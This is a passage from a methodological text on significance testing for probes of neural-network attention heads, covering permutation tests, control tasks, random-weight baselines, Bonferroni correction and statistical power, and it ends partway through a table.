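A permutation test estimates the distribution of chance accuracies empirically instead of calculating it. The researcher shuffles the 400 labels among the statements, leaves the activations unchanged, and again splits the data, trains the probes and averages the test accuracies. Each shuffle yields one null score per head. In *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017), the null hypothesis is that the data and the labels are independent.

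The researcher has to shuffle the labels before training. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes this from shuffling only after training, which tests whether one particular trained classifier is better than chance. Shuffling before training tests whether the procedure can learn any classifier that is better than chance, which is closer to the question of whether a head holds information.

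Any tuning should also be repeated each time the labels are shuffled. The probes in *From Behavior to Mechanism* had 8,192 input features and only 100 examples, so they could fit the training data perfectly whatever the labels were. The researchers chose the regularisation strength by cross-validation within the training data, then shuffled the labels and reran the entire procedure, including the cross-validation, 200 times for each layer.

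Permutation tests also deal with the overlap between splits. Each null score is an average over splits that overlap just as much as the real ones, so the researcher does not need the Nadeau-Bengio correction. Take the weaker head from the previous section, with a mean accuracy of 56%, and suppose that 3 of 200 shuffled labellings score at least as high. The p-value is then

(1 + 3)/(200 + 1) = 0.020

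This is close to the result of the corrected t-test, which gave a two-sided p-value of 0.035, or about 0.018 one-sided. The drawback is computing time. With 100 splits per labelling, 200 shuffles for 1,024 heads would take 20 million probes. With 15 splits it would take 3 million, but the real score would also have to be an average over 15 splits.

If the statements come in groups, the shuffling has to preserve the group structure. With minimal pairs, the researcher can swap the two labels within randomly chosen pairs, so that each pair still contains one true and one false statement. If all the statements about a story have the same label, the researcher should shuffle the labels of whole stories. Otherwise the null scores come from data with a different structure, and the p-value can be too high or too low.

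### Why the p-value adds one

In general, if b of the B null scores are at least as high as the real score, then

p = (1 + b)/(B + 1)

The ones in (b + 1)/(B + 1) count the real labelling. If the labels are meaningless, the real labelling is one more random labelling, so its score is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that at most b null scores reach it is therefore (b + 1)/(B + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves this and notes that we get the same value if we include the unshuffled labelling among the shuffles and take the proportion of scores that are at least as high as the real one.

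Many researchers have used b/B instead. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed that this rejects true null hypotheses too often. At a significance level of α, the actual rate is

(⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1)

where ⌊Bα⌋ is Bα rounded down. With 20 shuffles and a level of 0.05, it is 2/21, or 9.5%.

The bigger problem is that b/B can be exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have a p-value of zero, and no correction for multiple tests can remove them. With 1,024 uninformative heads and 100 shuffles each, about ten would have a p-value of zero, which would still be zero after the Bonferroni correction multiplied it by 1,024.

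Phipson and Smyth also point out that random shuffles can repeat each other or reproduce the original labels, which makes the exact p-value slightly smaller than the formula gives. The difference is negligible for 200 true and 200 false statements, because there are about 10¹¹⁹ ways to arrange the labels.

With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 shuffles, 0.0099 for 100 and 0.0050 for 200. The test is valid for any B, but with 20 shuffles a head can pass at the 0.05 level only if its accuracy exceeds all 20 null scores. Twenty shuffles may be enough for a single planned test, but correcting for 1,024 heads requires many thousands.

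### What shuffling cannot rule out

If the true statements in the example are longer on average than the false ones, a head that tracks length will easily score above its accuracy on shuffled labels, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including length.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) deals with this problem in a study of how a small language model, Pythia-160M, learns categories of words during training. One baseline is a probe given only surface features, such as a word's frequency, its length in characters and whether it begins with a space. For another, the researchers checked for confounding by shuffling each category's labels 20 times, only among words with similar surface features. If length or frequency explained a probe's accuracy, the probe would do about as well on the shuffled labels.

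Both methods work for attention heads. A researcher could train a probe on length alone, using the same 100 splits, and apply the corrected t-test to the differences between its accuracy and the head's. They could also sort the statements into groups of similar length and shuffle within each group. Neither method protects against a confounder that nobody thought of.

Some researchers also require a minimum margin. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compares probes with null probes trained on shuffled labels, and counts a probe as successful only if its mean accuracy is significantly higher than the null's and exceeds it by at least 5%. The researchers chose this margin after looking at probes applied before the critical part of the sentence, where accuracy differed from the null by −2.62% to 1.65%. The margin is useful because their significance test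 is a t-test over repeated runs, which can make tiny differences significant if the runs reuse the same sentences.

A single run with random labels can serve as a quick check. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to predict which of four answers it would eventually give. Their main probe, which combined the activations of many tokens, reached 87.98% accuracy in its best layer. The same kind of probe trained with random labels reached 28.24% in its best layer, which is about chance. A p-value based on only one random-label score cannot fall below 0.5, but the 60-point gap is large enough that no p-value is needed.

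Boppana and colleagues also concluded that the probe was reading out the answer rather than working it out. Their random labels cannot show this, because when every question gets a random label, training on some questions doesn't help the probe predict the labels of others, so even a very powerful probe would score at chance.

### Random labels for each word

Random labels test a probe's own power better if the probe can learn them. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each distinct word in the vocabulary (a word type) one random label for all its occurrences. In a part-of-speech task with 45 tags, for example, "dog" might always have the adverb tag. A probe can learn this label from the training sentences and apply it to the test sentences, but only by recognising "dog" and memorising its tag.

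They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows some of their results, in percentage points, for part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a 2018 language model.

| Probe | Activations | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 |
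| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 |

The MLP is as accurate as the linear probe, but it scores 92.8% on the control task, so much of its accuracy on the real task could come from memorising words. Hewitt and Liang found that even linear probes can memorise a lot. Probes on layer 2 are slightly less accurate than probes on layer 1 but more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that this may explain the difference in accuracy.

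The same trade-off can affect rankings. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared two probes that predicted grammatical properties from small sets of neurons. The more accurate probe was generally less selective. In some cases it was more accurate with randomly chosen neurons than the other probe was with its own top-ranked neurons. High accuracy can therefore reflect the probe's capacity to memorise more than the choice of neurons.

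Selectivity is a difference between two accuracies and has no p-value of its own. A researcher could compute one by drawing the control labels B times and applying the permutation formula, but the result would be approximate because a word's real label can change from one use to another. "Love", for example, can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for this reason. A control task does not much resemble language, because its ideal solution is a lookup table that guesses the most common label for unfamiliar words.

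*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a second objection, that control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. The paper ran the control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially for all three of its probing methods. Low selectivity may therefore reflect how clearly the model represents word identity rather than a defect in the probe.

For true and false statements, a control task makes sense only if something recurs across statements. In the version of the 1,024-head example with four statements per story, the story recurs, so the researcher could give each story a random label. If statements from one story can land in both the training and test sets, a probe that merely recognises the story will do well on this task, and its accuracy on the real labels may also come from recognising stories. If the split keeps each story's statements together, the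 control accuracy returns to about 50% and the control task adds nothing to ordinary shuffling. For studies of this kind, careful splitting provides most of the benefit of a control task.

### Networks with random weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar false results in research on neural networks.

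Its first demonstration uses an untrained version of BERT, an early transformer, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens. They then extracted principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and correlated each one with whether the review was positive. For some combinations of layer and component, the correlation had a p-value below 0.05. A simple probe also predicted sentiment with better than trivial cross-validated accuracy.

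The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they do not expect the individual correlations to survive such a correction. They consider this an easier case than results that are far better than chance but no better than those from a random network.

A probe can beat chance on a network with random weights because those weights preserve some information about the input. Each word still has its own vector, so reviews with "wonderful" and reviews with "dreadful" have different average activations, and a probe can learn the difference. A significant result against guessing or shuffled labels therefore correctly shows that the activations carry information about sentiment, but it does not show that the network learned to represent sentiment.

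The remedy is to take null scores from random networks. The researcher draws new random weights B times, trains the same probe on each network's activations, and applies the same formula, (1 + b)/(B + 1). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such tests with B = 100.

The sentiment experiment used 1,000 sentences and 10-fold cross-validation. Every layer of the pretrained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. At a significance level of 0.05, a layer is indistinguishable if at least five of the 100 random networks match or beat it. The later layers showed a clear upward trend relative to the random networks, so a larger study might find a difference there.

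The second test used part-of-speech tags on 500 sentences from a standard data set. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in earlier work. Only the results in those layers remained significant when compared with the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than when compared with a baseline that always predicts the most common tag.

The third test repeated an experiment on whether language models represent geography. The researchers averaged the activations of Pythia-160M over the tokens of place names and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. This time they randomised only the transformer layers and kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates (an R² of about 0.45), which is about 100 standard deviations above guessing. Passing them through random layers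 lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline.

The geography result is the clearest of the three because it separates what the embeddings contain from what the later layers add. The embeddings already contained most of the geographic information, so someone who tested the last layer only against guessing would wrongly credit the whole network with it.

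The researchers caution that a failed test does not show an absence of information. The layers of BERT that did not beat the random networks still contain information about parts of speech, much of which is available in the word embeddings and survives random layers. The test measures how much the trained model adds to this. Hewitt and Liang had found the same problem with ELMo, whose second layer barely beats an untrained network on accuracy. Its much higher selectivity suggests that it has still learned something about parts of speech.

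Random baselines have also scored close to trained models in tests of sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features intended to be interpretable. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that common autoencoder quality scores were often similar for trained and random transformers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, autoencoders with some parts restricted to random values scored 0.69 on a probing task, against 0.72 for fully trained ones.

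For the 1,024-head example, this test would require 100 sets of random weights and 40,000 passes through the network, but no language model training. The heads in a random layer are interchangeable, so the researcher can compare each real head with the head of the same number in every random network. Keeping the trained embeddings is usually better, since a claim about a head concerns what happens after them.

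*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other ways to create null scores, including randomly rotating the activations. Rotation would not work for a regularised logistic-regression probe that reads a head's output, because training on the rotated vectors produces weights rotated in the same way, with the same penalty and the same accuracy.

### Effects that appear where nothing happens

A null hypothesis can also fail because zero is the wrong baseline. *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) studied how a language model with 1,600 heads assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The model chose from 5,651 codes and wrote each one a character at a time. Saha Roy replaced a head's output with its average over the text, rather than using probes, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the character it had written. The effect is positive if the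 head supported that choice and negative if the head opposed it.

Saha Roy checked the method on data where there was nothing to find. From each of 100 texts in which the model reasoned about a case, he took 20 random positions in ordinary prose, away from any code, and treated a random letter as the model's choice. He then tested whether each head's mean effect was zero, using a procedure that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. Even so, 309 heads tested as positive and 282 as negative, together more than a third of all heads.

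These effects were real but unrelated to choosing a code. Some heads sharpen or flatten the model's preferences among letters throughout the text, so removing them changes the measurement everywhere. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's effect at the random positions from its effect at the real decisions. When he tested one half of the random positions against the other half in the same way, no heads passed.

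That check shows that the corrected procedure does not find effects where none exist, but it does not show that the heads it finds are important. For the first letter of a code, 429 heads still had a significant positive effect after the subtraction, and 546 had a significant negative one. Most of these effects were small, so Saha Roy ranked the heads by the size of their effects and tested the top ones together. Removing the top eight reduced the model's preference for the letter it had chosen by 62%, while removing eight random heads barely changed it.

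An earlier version of the study measured how closely each head's output pointed in a fixed direction. Every head has some stable alignment with any direction, so testing that alignment against zero was bound to produce false positives. The test flagged heads in every one of 800 simulated trials with no real effect.

Saha Roy's appendix also reports that bootstrap p-values produced 13 false discoveries in a check on pure noise. He concluded that they were too coarse to use with a correction for multiple tests. This kind of bootstrap p-value depends on the share of resamples in which the mean effect falls on the other side of zero. If there are no such resamples, the p-value is exactly zero and passes any correction, as in Phipson and Smyth's gene example.

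With 1,600 heads and 1,000 resamples, the number Saha Roy used for confidence intervals, about three heads would get a p-value of zero from noise alone. With 200 resamples, about 16 would. Adding one to the count, as in a permutation test, would prevent the zeros, but then the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.001, far above the 0.00003 that the strictest step of the correction requires. Saha Roy switched to a t-test on the 100 per-text averages, which can produce p-values of any size.

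Researchers who probe heads can run a similar check with little effort by shuffling the labels once, running the complete analysis as if the labels were real, and counting the heads that test as informative. At a significance level of 0.05 without correction, about 50 of 1,024 heads should do so, though the number can vary a lot because heads in the same model are correlated. A much higher count points to a faulty test, such as the uncorrected t-test over seeds.

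## Bonferroni correction across all heads

If none of the 1,024 heads in the example carries any information, testing each at a level of 0.05 produces about 51 false positives on average (1,024 × 0.05 = 51.2). If the tests are independent, the chance of no false positives is 0.95¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁻²³, so at least one is practically certain. Even with 14 independent tests, at least one false positive is more likely than not.

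Bonferroni correction accounts for multiple testing by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. It is named after the Italian mathematician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, whose inequalities justify it.

### The family-wise error rate

A family is a set of tests whose errors the researcher wants to limit together. If V is the number of type I errors in the family, the family-wise error rate is the probability that V is at least 1:

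FWER = P(V ≥ 1)

The average of V differs from the family-wise error rate, which does not distinguish between one false positive and 50. Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, calls this average the per family error rate and gives the example of 100 tests at a level of 0.05. If all the null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, the family-wise error rate is 0.99, while the per family error rate is 5.

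A useful method has to keep the family-wise error rate below the chosen limit no matter which of the 1,024 heads are informative. Statisticians call this strong control. A researcher who expects some heads to be informative needs it, because a method that controls the error rate only when all heads are uninformative may too often lead them to label an uninformative head as informative.

### Why dividing by the number of heads works

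The proof requires valid p-values, which means that for any number t, the p-value of a true null hypothesis has a probability of at most t of being at or below t (Karabatsos, 2025, *Bayesian Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis of Multiple Test Procedures Under Dependence*).

Suppose that a model has m heads, that m₀ of them are uninformative, and that the researcher rejects a head's null hypothesis when its p-value is at most α/m. Number the heads so that the uninformative ones come first. Then

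P(V ≥ 1) = P(p₁ ≤ α/m or p₂ ≤ α/m or … or pₘ₀ ≤ α/m)

≤ P(p₁ ≤ α/m) + P(p₂ ≤ α/m) + … + P(pₘ₀ ≤ α/m)

≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α

The second line follows from the first by the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, because the sum counts an outcome twice if two of the events happen together. The next step holds because the p-values are valid, and the last because m₀ cannot exceed m. The bound holds for any m₀ up to m, so it gives strong control.

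The sum in the second line is also the average of V. With α = 0.05, Bonferroni correction therefore limits the average number of false positives to 0.05 per study, or one per 20 studies.

The proof does not require the tests to be independent, although *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* points out that many people believe the correction does. This matters because tests on attention heads are not independent. All the probes in the example classify the same 80 test statements, and the heads in a layer all compute their outputs from the same token vectors. If the true statements in the test set share an irrelevant feature that many heads pick up, many probes will score well together.

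Suppose, as an extreme case of correlation, that all 1,024 heads were uninformative and exact copies of each other. Without correction, all of them would pass 5% of the time and none would pass otherwise, so the average would still be 51 false positives. With Bonferroni correction, the family-wise error rate would be only 0.005%, because there would be only one distinct test. If the 32 heads within each layer were copies but the layers were independent, the rate would be 0.16%. For 1,024 independent heads it is 4.88%, and it can reach 5% only if no two uninformative heads ever pass together.

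So positive correlation makes the correction stricter than it has to be, which costs statistical power. It cannot make the correction too lenient.

### Levels, p-values and intervals

For the 1,024-head example, the level for each head is

0.05/1,024 = 4.9 × 10⁻⁵

Under the normal approximation, a head passes if its accuracy on 80 test statements is at least 0.5 + z × √(0.25/80). For a one-sided test without correction, z is 1.645 and the threshold is about 0.59. With correction, z is 3.90 and the threshold is about 0.72. Under exact binomial probabilities, a head needs 58 correct answers with correction and 48 without. The probability of guessing 58 or more correctly is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the permitted level, so the family-wise error rate is at most 3.6%.

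Equivalently, the researcher can leave the level at 0.05 and multiply each p-value by the number of tests:

corrected p = min(1, m × p)

The minimum caps the corrected p-value at 1, the largest value a probability can take. Corrected p-values are convenient in a paper because readers can compare them with whatever significance level they prefer. The table shows some for a single split.

| Correct out of 80 | Accuracy | p-value | Corrected p-value |
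|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 60.0% | 0.046 | 1 |
| 54 | 67.5% | 0.0012 | 1 |
| 57 | 71.3% | 0.000092 | 0.094 |
| 58 | 72.5% | 0.000035 | 0.036 |
| 64 | 80.0% | 0.00000003 | 0.00003 |

A head with 54 correct answers would be significant if it were the only one tested, but its corrected p-value is 1 because about one in 1,024 uninformative heads scores at least that high.

Averaging over 100 splits lowers the mean accuracy a head needs for significance. Given how much its accuracy varies, the weaker head from the earlier sections would need about 61% to pass the one-sided t-test at the Bonferroni level. Its mean accuracy is 56%, and its corrected p-value is 1. Some caution is necessary because Nadeau and Bengio checked their formula at a significance level of 10%, and small errors in the standard error matter much more at 0.005%.

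The same correction works for confidence intervals. Each interval's confidence level rises from 95% to 1 − 0.05/1,024, or 99.995%, and the normal multiplier rises from 1.96 to 4.06. These intervals are called simultaneous because, by the same union bound, all 1,024 contain their true values with a probability of at least 95%.

| Result for one head | Ordinary 95% interval | Simultaneous interval |
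|---|---|---|
| 64 of 80 correct on one split (Wilson) | 70.0% to 87.3% | 57.6% to 92.2% |
| Mean of 80.0% over 100 splits (Nadeau-Bengio) | 75.4% to 84.6% | 70.3% to 89.7% |

The intervals are about twice as wide, which lets readers rely on the interval for any head, including one they picked because of its high score.

The levels do not have to be equal, because the proof works for any levels that add up to 0.05, provided the researcher fixes them before looking at the results. Someone who expects truth to be detectable in ten middle layers could divide 0.04 equally among the 320 heads in those layers and 0.01 among the other 704. A head in the middle layers would then need 57 correct answers, and any other head would need 59. The gain is small, and a researcher who guesses the wrong layers makes the relevant heads harder to detect.

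### Šidák's correction

If the tests are independent, the family-wise error rate can be calculated exactly instead of bounded. When all m null hypotheses are true and each test uses the level a, the probability that no head passes is (1 − a)ᵐ. Setting this equal to 1 − α and solving for a gives

a = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m)

For 1,024 heads, Šidák's correction gives a per-head significance threshold of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, compared with Bonferroni's 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. A head in the example needs 58 correct answers to pass either threshold.

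The difference is tiny in larger families too. Karabatsos applied both methods to 28,679 p-values from a survey of students in US schools. Bonferroni correction left 23,895 of them significant, and Šidák correction left 23,901.

Šidák's correction is conservative when tests are positively dependent, but it can allow too many false positives when they are negatively dependent, for example when one head tends to score well on the data sets where another scores badly. Strong negative dependence between probes for the same label seems unlikely, but there is little reason to take even a small risk for such a small gain.

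### What counts as the family

Choosing m, the number of tests, is often harder than it looks. A sensible rule is to count every test that could have produced a result worth reporting. If the researcher would have reported a head that tracks sentiment as readily as one that tracks truth, the probes for both labels count toward m.

Earlier researchers studying attention heads did not always correct for multiple comparisons. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, were among the first to argue that claims about heads need significance tests. They studied the 144 heads of BERT and four possible roles, such as attending to neighbouring words. For each head and role, they measured how much more attention the head paid to the relevant tokens than to the average token, and tested whether the mean ratio over 1,000 inputs was above 3. Such a test can prevent mistakes that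 come from relying on the average alone. For example, one head had an average above 3 because of a few extreme inputs, but failed the test.

That is up to 576 tests for each of the four language tasks, all at a level of 0.05, and the paper mentions no correction. A correction would probably have changed few results, since only 1.8% of the p-values lay between 0.05 and 0.95 and the rest were close to 0 or 1. Probes trained on a few hundred statements rarely give such clear results.

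The table shows how quickly a family of tests can grow. It starts with the 1,024-head example and adds further choices, assuming that the researcher would report a success in any combination of them.

| What the researcher tries | Tests | Level for each test | Correct answers needed out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 heads | 1,024 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 58 |
| … for 3 labels | 3,072 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 59 |
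| … at 5 token positions | 15,360 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 61 |
| … in 2 models of the same size | 30,720 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 61 |
| … with 10 versions of the analysis | 307,200 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 63 |

The last family is 300 times as large as the first, but the threshold rises by only five correct answers, because each additional correct answer in this range divides the p-value by about three. A researcher who is unsure whether to count some tests therefore loses little by counting them.

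Averaging a head's accuracy over 100 seeds does not enlarge the family of tests, because it produces one test for each head. Testing each seed separately and reporting any success would produce 102,400 tests. Requirements that a head must meet together do not add to the count either. If a head has to beat both chance and a probe that sees only the length of the statement, the second test cannot make the head more likely to pass.

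A paper doesn't always need to treat all its tests as one family. If it makes one claim about each of two models, and neither claim depends on the other, two families of 1,024 tests are defensible. The 5% limit then applies to each model separately, and the probability of an error somewhere in the paper can be close to 10%. A narrower question also allows a smaller family. Testing only whether layer 14 contains an informative head takes 32 tests, and a head there needs just 54 correct answers, provided that the researcher chose layer 14 beforehand.

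Testing at several training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, also multiplies the number of tests. *Start Making Sense(s)* tested at every checkpoint whether each head attends more to a word that resolves an ambiguity than it generally does to the preceding word. The paper corrected over all heads and checkpoints together, which is the right family of tests for a study that would have reported a head emerging at any stage of training. Its correction controlled the false discovery rate instead of the family-wise error rate, and 11 heads remained significant in the model with 410 million parameters.

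#### Analyses that never reach the paper

The hardest tests to count are those the researcher tried and dropped. Suppose someone probes one head, finds nothing, and tries again with weaker regularisation, then with the average over all tokens, then without the longest statements, and so on. Five independent attempts at a level of 0.05 would give a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Real attempts share most of their data, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

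*Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* treats such choices as a multiple testing problem, in which each version of the analysis is one test in the family and the researcher reports the smallest p-value. The paper focuses mainly on the case where all the null hypotheses are true. It argues that if some version of a vaguely defined hypothesis is correct, mistakenly reporting a closely related version is not fundamentally misleading.

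That is reasonable for different analyses of one head, but not for different heads, because the finding is usually which head holds the information. A researcher who steers head 7 of layer 12 when the information is in head 20 has chosen the wrong head. A correction across heads therefore has to hold even when some null hypotheses are false, as Bonferroni's does.

Automated research increases the number of attempts, but can also make them easier to count. Kendiukhov (2026), in *What topological and geometric structure do biological foundation models learn?*, had a language model propose and test hypotheses about two models trained on gene activity in single cells. It tried 141 hypotheses in 52 rounds and recorded every failure. The Bonferroni correction requires this full record because it divides the significance level by the number of hypotheses tried. At the corrected level of 0.05/141,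 67 hypotheses remained significant, including 15 of the 18 that the paper presents as its main findings.

The 67 is probably too high, though. Many hypotheses had no single p-value, so Kendiukhov counted how many of their individual test results exceeded the 95th percentile of their null scores, and applied a binomial test to the count. A binomial test assumes independent results, but some of these differed only in the seed or the layer, so the p-values are probably too small. The uncorrected t-test over seeds has much the same problem. Fewer than 15 hypotheses passed the paper's strictest check, which compared each effect with several kinds of null scores at once.

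#### The case against correcting

Rubin argues that researchers often correct unnecessarily. In his view, correction is needed only for a claim that any one of several significant results would support, such as "some head in this model tracks truth". A claim about one particular head depends on a single test, whose error rate stays at 5% even if the researcher runs millions of others, so correcting it only reduces power.

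This is right for a head the researcher named in advance, for example because an earlier paper had found it. The researcher can test that head at 0.05 even if the same program computes the accuracies of the other 1,023. It is much less convincing when the researcher searches all the heads and reports whichever pass, because the researcher would have reported other heads if those had passed instead. Each uninformative head still has only a 5% chance of passing, but if no head is informative, every reported head is a false positive. Readers see only the heads that passed, so the 5% rate is little help in judging the reported claims.

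Strong control lets a researcher name every head that passes, because the proof covers any mixture of informative and uninformative heads. The list will include an uninformative head in at most 5% of studies. Rubin also holds that a researcher who corrects should claim only that at least one head is informative, since a joint test cannot show which of its hypotheses is false, but strong control does not require this restriction.

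### How many shuffles a corrected test needs

Since the smallest possible p-value from B shuffles of the labels is 1/(B + 1), a head can pass the Bonferroni level only if

1/(B + 1) ≤ 0.05/1,024, so B ≥ 20,479

In general, testing m heads at a level of 0.05 requires at least 20m − 1 shuffles. With fewer, no head can pass, however accurate its probe is. With exactly 20,479 shuffles, the minimum for 1,024 heads, an informative head fails if its probe scores as well on even one shuffle as on the real labels. With ten times as many shuffles, a head can still pass with eight such results.

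With 15 splits for each shuffle, 20,479 shuffles of all 1,024 heads require about 315 million probes. Most of these are unnecessary, because a head fails as soon as one null score equals or exceeds its real score, and the researcher can then stop testing it. A first round of 200 shuffles takes about 3 million probes and eliminates all but about five of every 1,024 uninformative heads. If 30 heads remain, including the informative ones, the other 20,279 shuffles take another 9 million probes. The same heads pass as if the researcher had completed every shuffle for every head.

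Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ran into this limit in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, a study of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They compared 12 ways of finding heads that attend to the part of an image that a question is about, combining two kinds of question, three choices of the tokens whose attention to measure, and two collections of images. Each way selected 100 heads. They then stopped these heads from attending to the image and measured how much this reduced the model's probability of a correct answer.

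The researchers compared each set with 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in every layer. Seven of the 12 sets had a larger effect than all 20 of their random sets, which gives the lowest possible p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. Each of these seven results is significant at 0.05 when taken alone. But the researchers corrected for 12 tests with Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni correction that starts with the same threshold and requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/12, or 0.0042. With only 20 random sets per comparison, no result could have met that threshold.

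Kadir and Sonntag recognised the problem and repeated the test with 250 random sets for two of the settings. Both settings beat all 250 sets, which gives a p-value of 1/251, or 0.048 after correction. The other ten settings were tested against only 20 random sets, so five of the seven promising results remain undecided rather than negative.

The corrected p-value of 0.048 makes the evidence for the two successful settings look weaker than it is. Their effects were 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the average of the random sets, and the p-value is close to 0.05 only because the number of random sets limits how small it can be. The corrected p-value also depends on which tests are counted as one family. The researchers tested the same 12 sets in a second way, by steering the heads' attention towards particular parts of the image, and found no set that did better than its random counterparts.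 If those 12 tests were included in the same family, the corrected p-value would be 0.096, and lowering it to 0.05 would require at least 479 random sets. Treating the two groups of tests as separate families is defensible because the paper draws a separate conclusion from each, but a few hundred more random sets would have kept the corrected p-value below 0.05 either way.

### What correction cannot do

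Bonferroni correction assumes valid p-values and does not fix invalid ones. At a level of 0.05, the t-test over 100 seeds that ignores the overlap between splits wrongly passed about 700 of 1,024 uninformative heads. With Bonferroni correction, it would still pass about 400, or about 800 with 1,000 seeds.

Bonferroni correction can magnify small errors in p-values. Phipson and Smyth describe 50,000 tests in which each p-value is too small by just 1/50,000. This error is negligible in a single test, but across all of them it makes at least one false positive likely, even after correction. Suppose the p-values of 1,024 heads are each too small by 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The probability that an uninformative head passes then rises from 0.00005 to 0.001, and with independent tests the family-wise error rate rises from 5% to 65%. The size of this increase depends on the relative error of the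 smallest p-values, which are the hardest to calculate accurately.

Correction also helps little when almost every head passes. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) measured how changes in a model's instructions affected 96 heads in four layers. After correction for multiple tests, 94 of the 96 effects were significant, and the paper calls the correction uninformative. With enough data, even very small effects become significant, so the useful question is which heads have large ones. The head of most interest in one layer had a clear effect, but six of the 72 heads in the other three layers had effects at least as large.

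*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which explanations of neural networks go wrong. The first is estimation error, which includes missing corrections for multiple tests and variation between seeds and data sets. No significance level protects against the other three, in which the explanation fits the network poorly, several incompatible explanations fit it equally well, or the researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another.

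*The Anxiety of Influence* tested the 144 heads of GPT-2 small at a level of 0.05/144 to find heads that detect whether a word has already appeared in the text. In 100 sentences with a repeated word, four heads attended to the earlier occurrence at least 50 times as strongly as they attended to earlier words in sentences without repetition. Their p-values were below 10⁻²⁰, which would remain significant even after correction for 10¹⁸ tests.

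One of the four, head 0 in layer 3, turned out to do something other than detect repetition. A head that detects repetition should mostly ignore the earlier text when a new word comes up, though it may make more mistakes as the number of different words increases. In a first experiment, the head's mistakes increased in this way, and a theoretical curve fitted them almost perfectly. But the texts with more different words were also longer, so the increase may have been due to length.

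In a second experiment, every text had 200 tokens and only the number of different words varied. The head responded to every new word, even when the earlier text contained only five different words, and so did ordinary comparison heads. The head attends to all earlier text, including any repeated words. The paper reclassified it and kept the other three. The original test had correctly shown that the head attends to repeated words, and a stricter significance level would not have shown why.

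## The cost in statistical power, and less strict corrections

Bonferroni correction reduces false positives, but it makes a test miss more informative heads. The number of extra misses depends mainly on the accuracy of those heads' probes and the number of test statements. Other corrections miss fewer informative heads, either because they use the data better or because they allow more false positives.

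### The power to detect one head

Suppose the probe for one head has a true accuracy of 65%, and a researcher tests it against guessing on 80 independent statements. Without correction, the head passes if its observed accuracy is above 0.592, under the normal approximation from the previous section. The observed accuracy has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of √(0.65 × 0.35/80) = 0.053. The threshold is 1.09 standard deviations below the mean, so the head passes 86% of the time.

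Bonferroni correction over 1,024 heads raises the threshold to 0.718, which is 1.27 standard deviations above 0.65, and the power falls to 10%. If ten heads in the model had a true accuracy of 0.65, the corrected test would find about one of them, while the uncorrected test would find eight or nine, along with nearly 50 uninformative heads.

Researchers often aim for a power of 80%. For a head with true accuracy p, the number of test statements this takes is

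n = ((0.5 × z + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))/(p − 0.5))²

where z is the multiplier behind the threshold, 1.645 without correction or 3.90 with it, and 0.84 is the point that a normal variable stays below 80% of the time. For p = 0.65, the answer is 67 statements without correction and 246 with it.

The correction only slightly reduces the power to detect strong heads. With 80 statements, a head with a true accuracy of 80% still passes the corrected test about 97% of the time, but a head with a true accuracy of 60% passes only about 2% of the time. Detecting the weaker head with a power of 80% would require 558 statements.

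### Why the cost grows slowly with the number of heads

The table shows how the number of tests affects a head with a true accuracy of 65%.

| Tests | Statements needed for 80% power | Power with 80 statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 86% |
| 32 | 157 | 39% |
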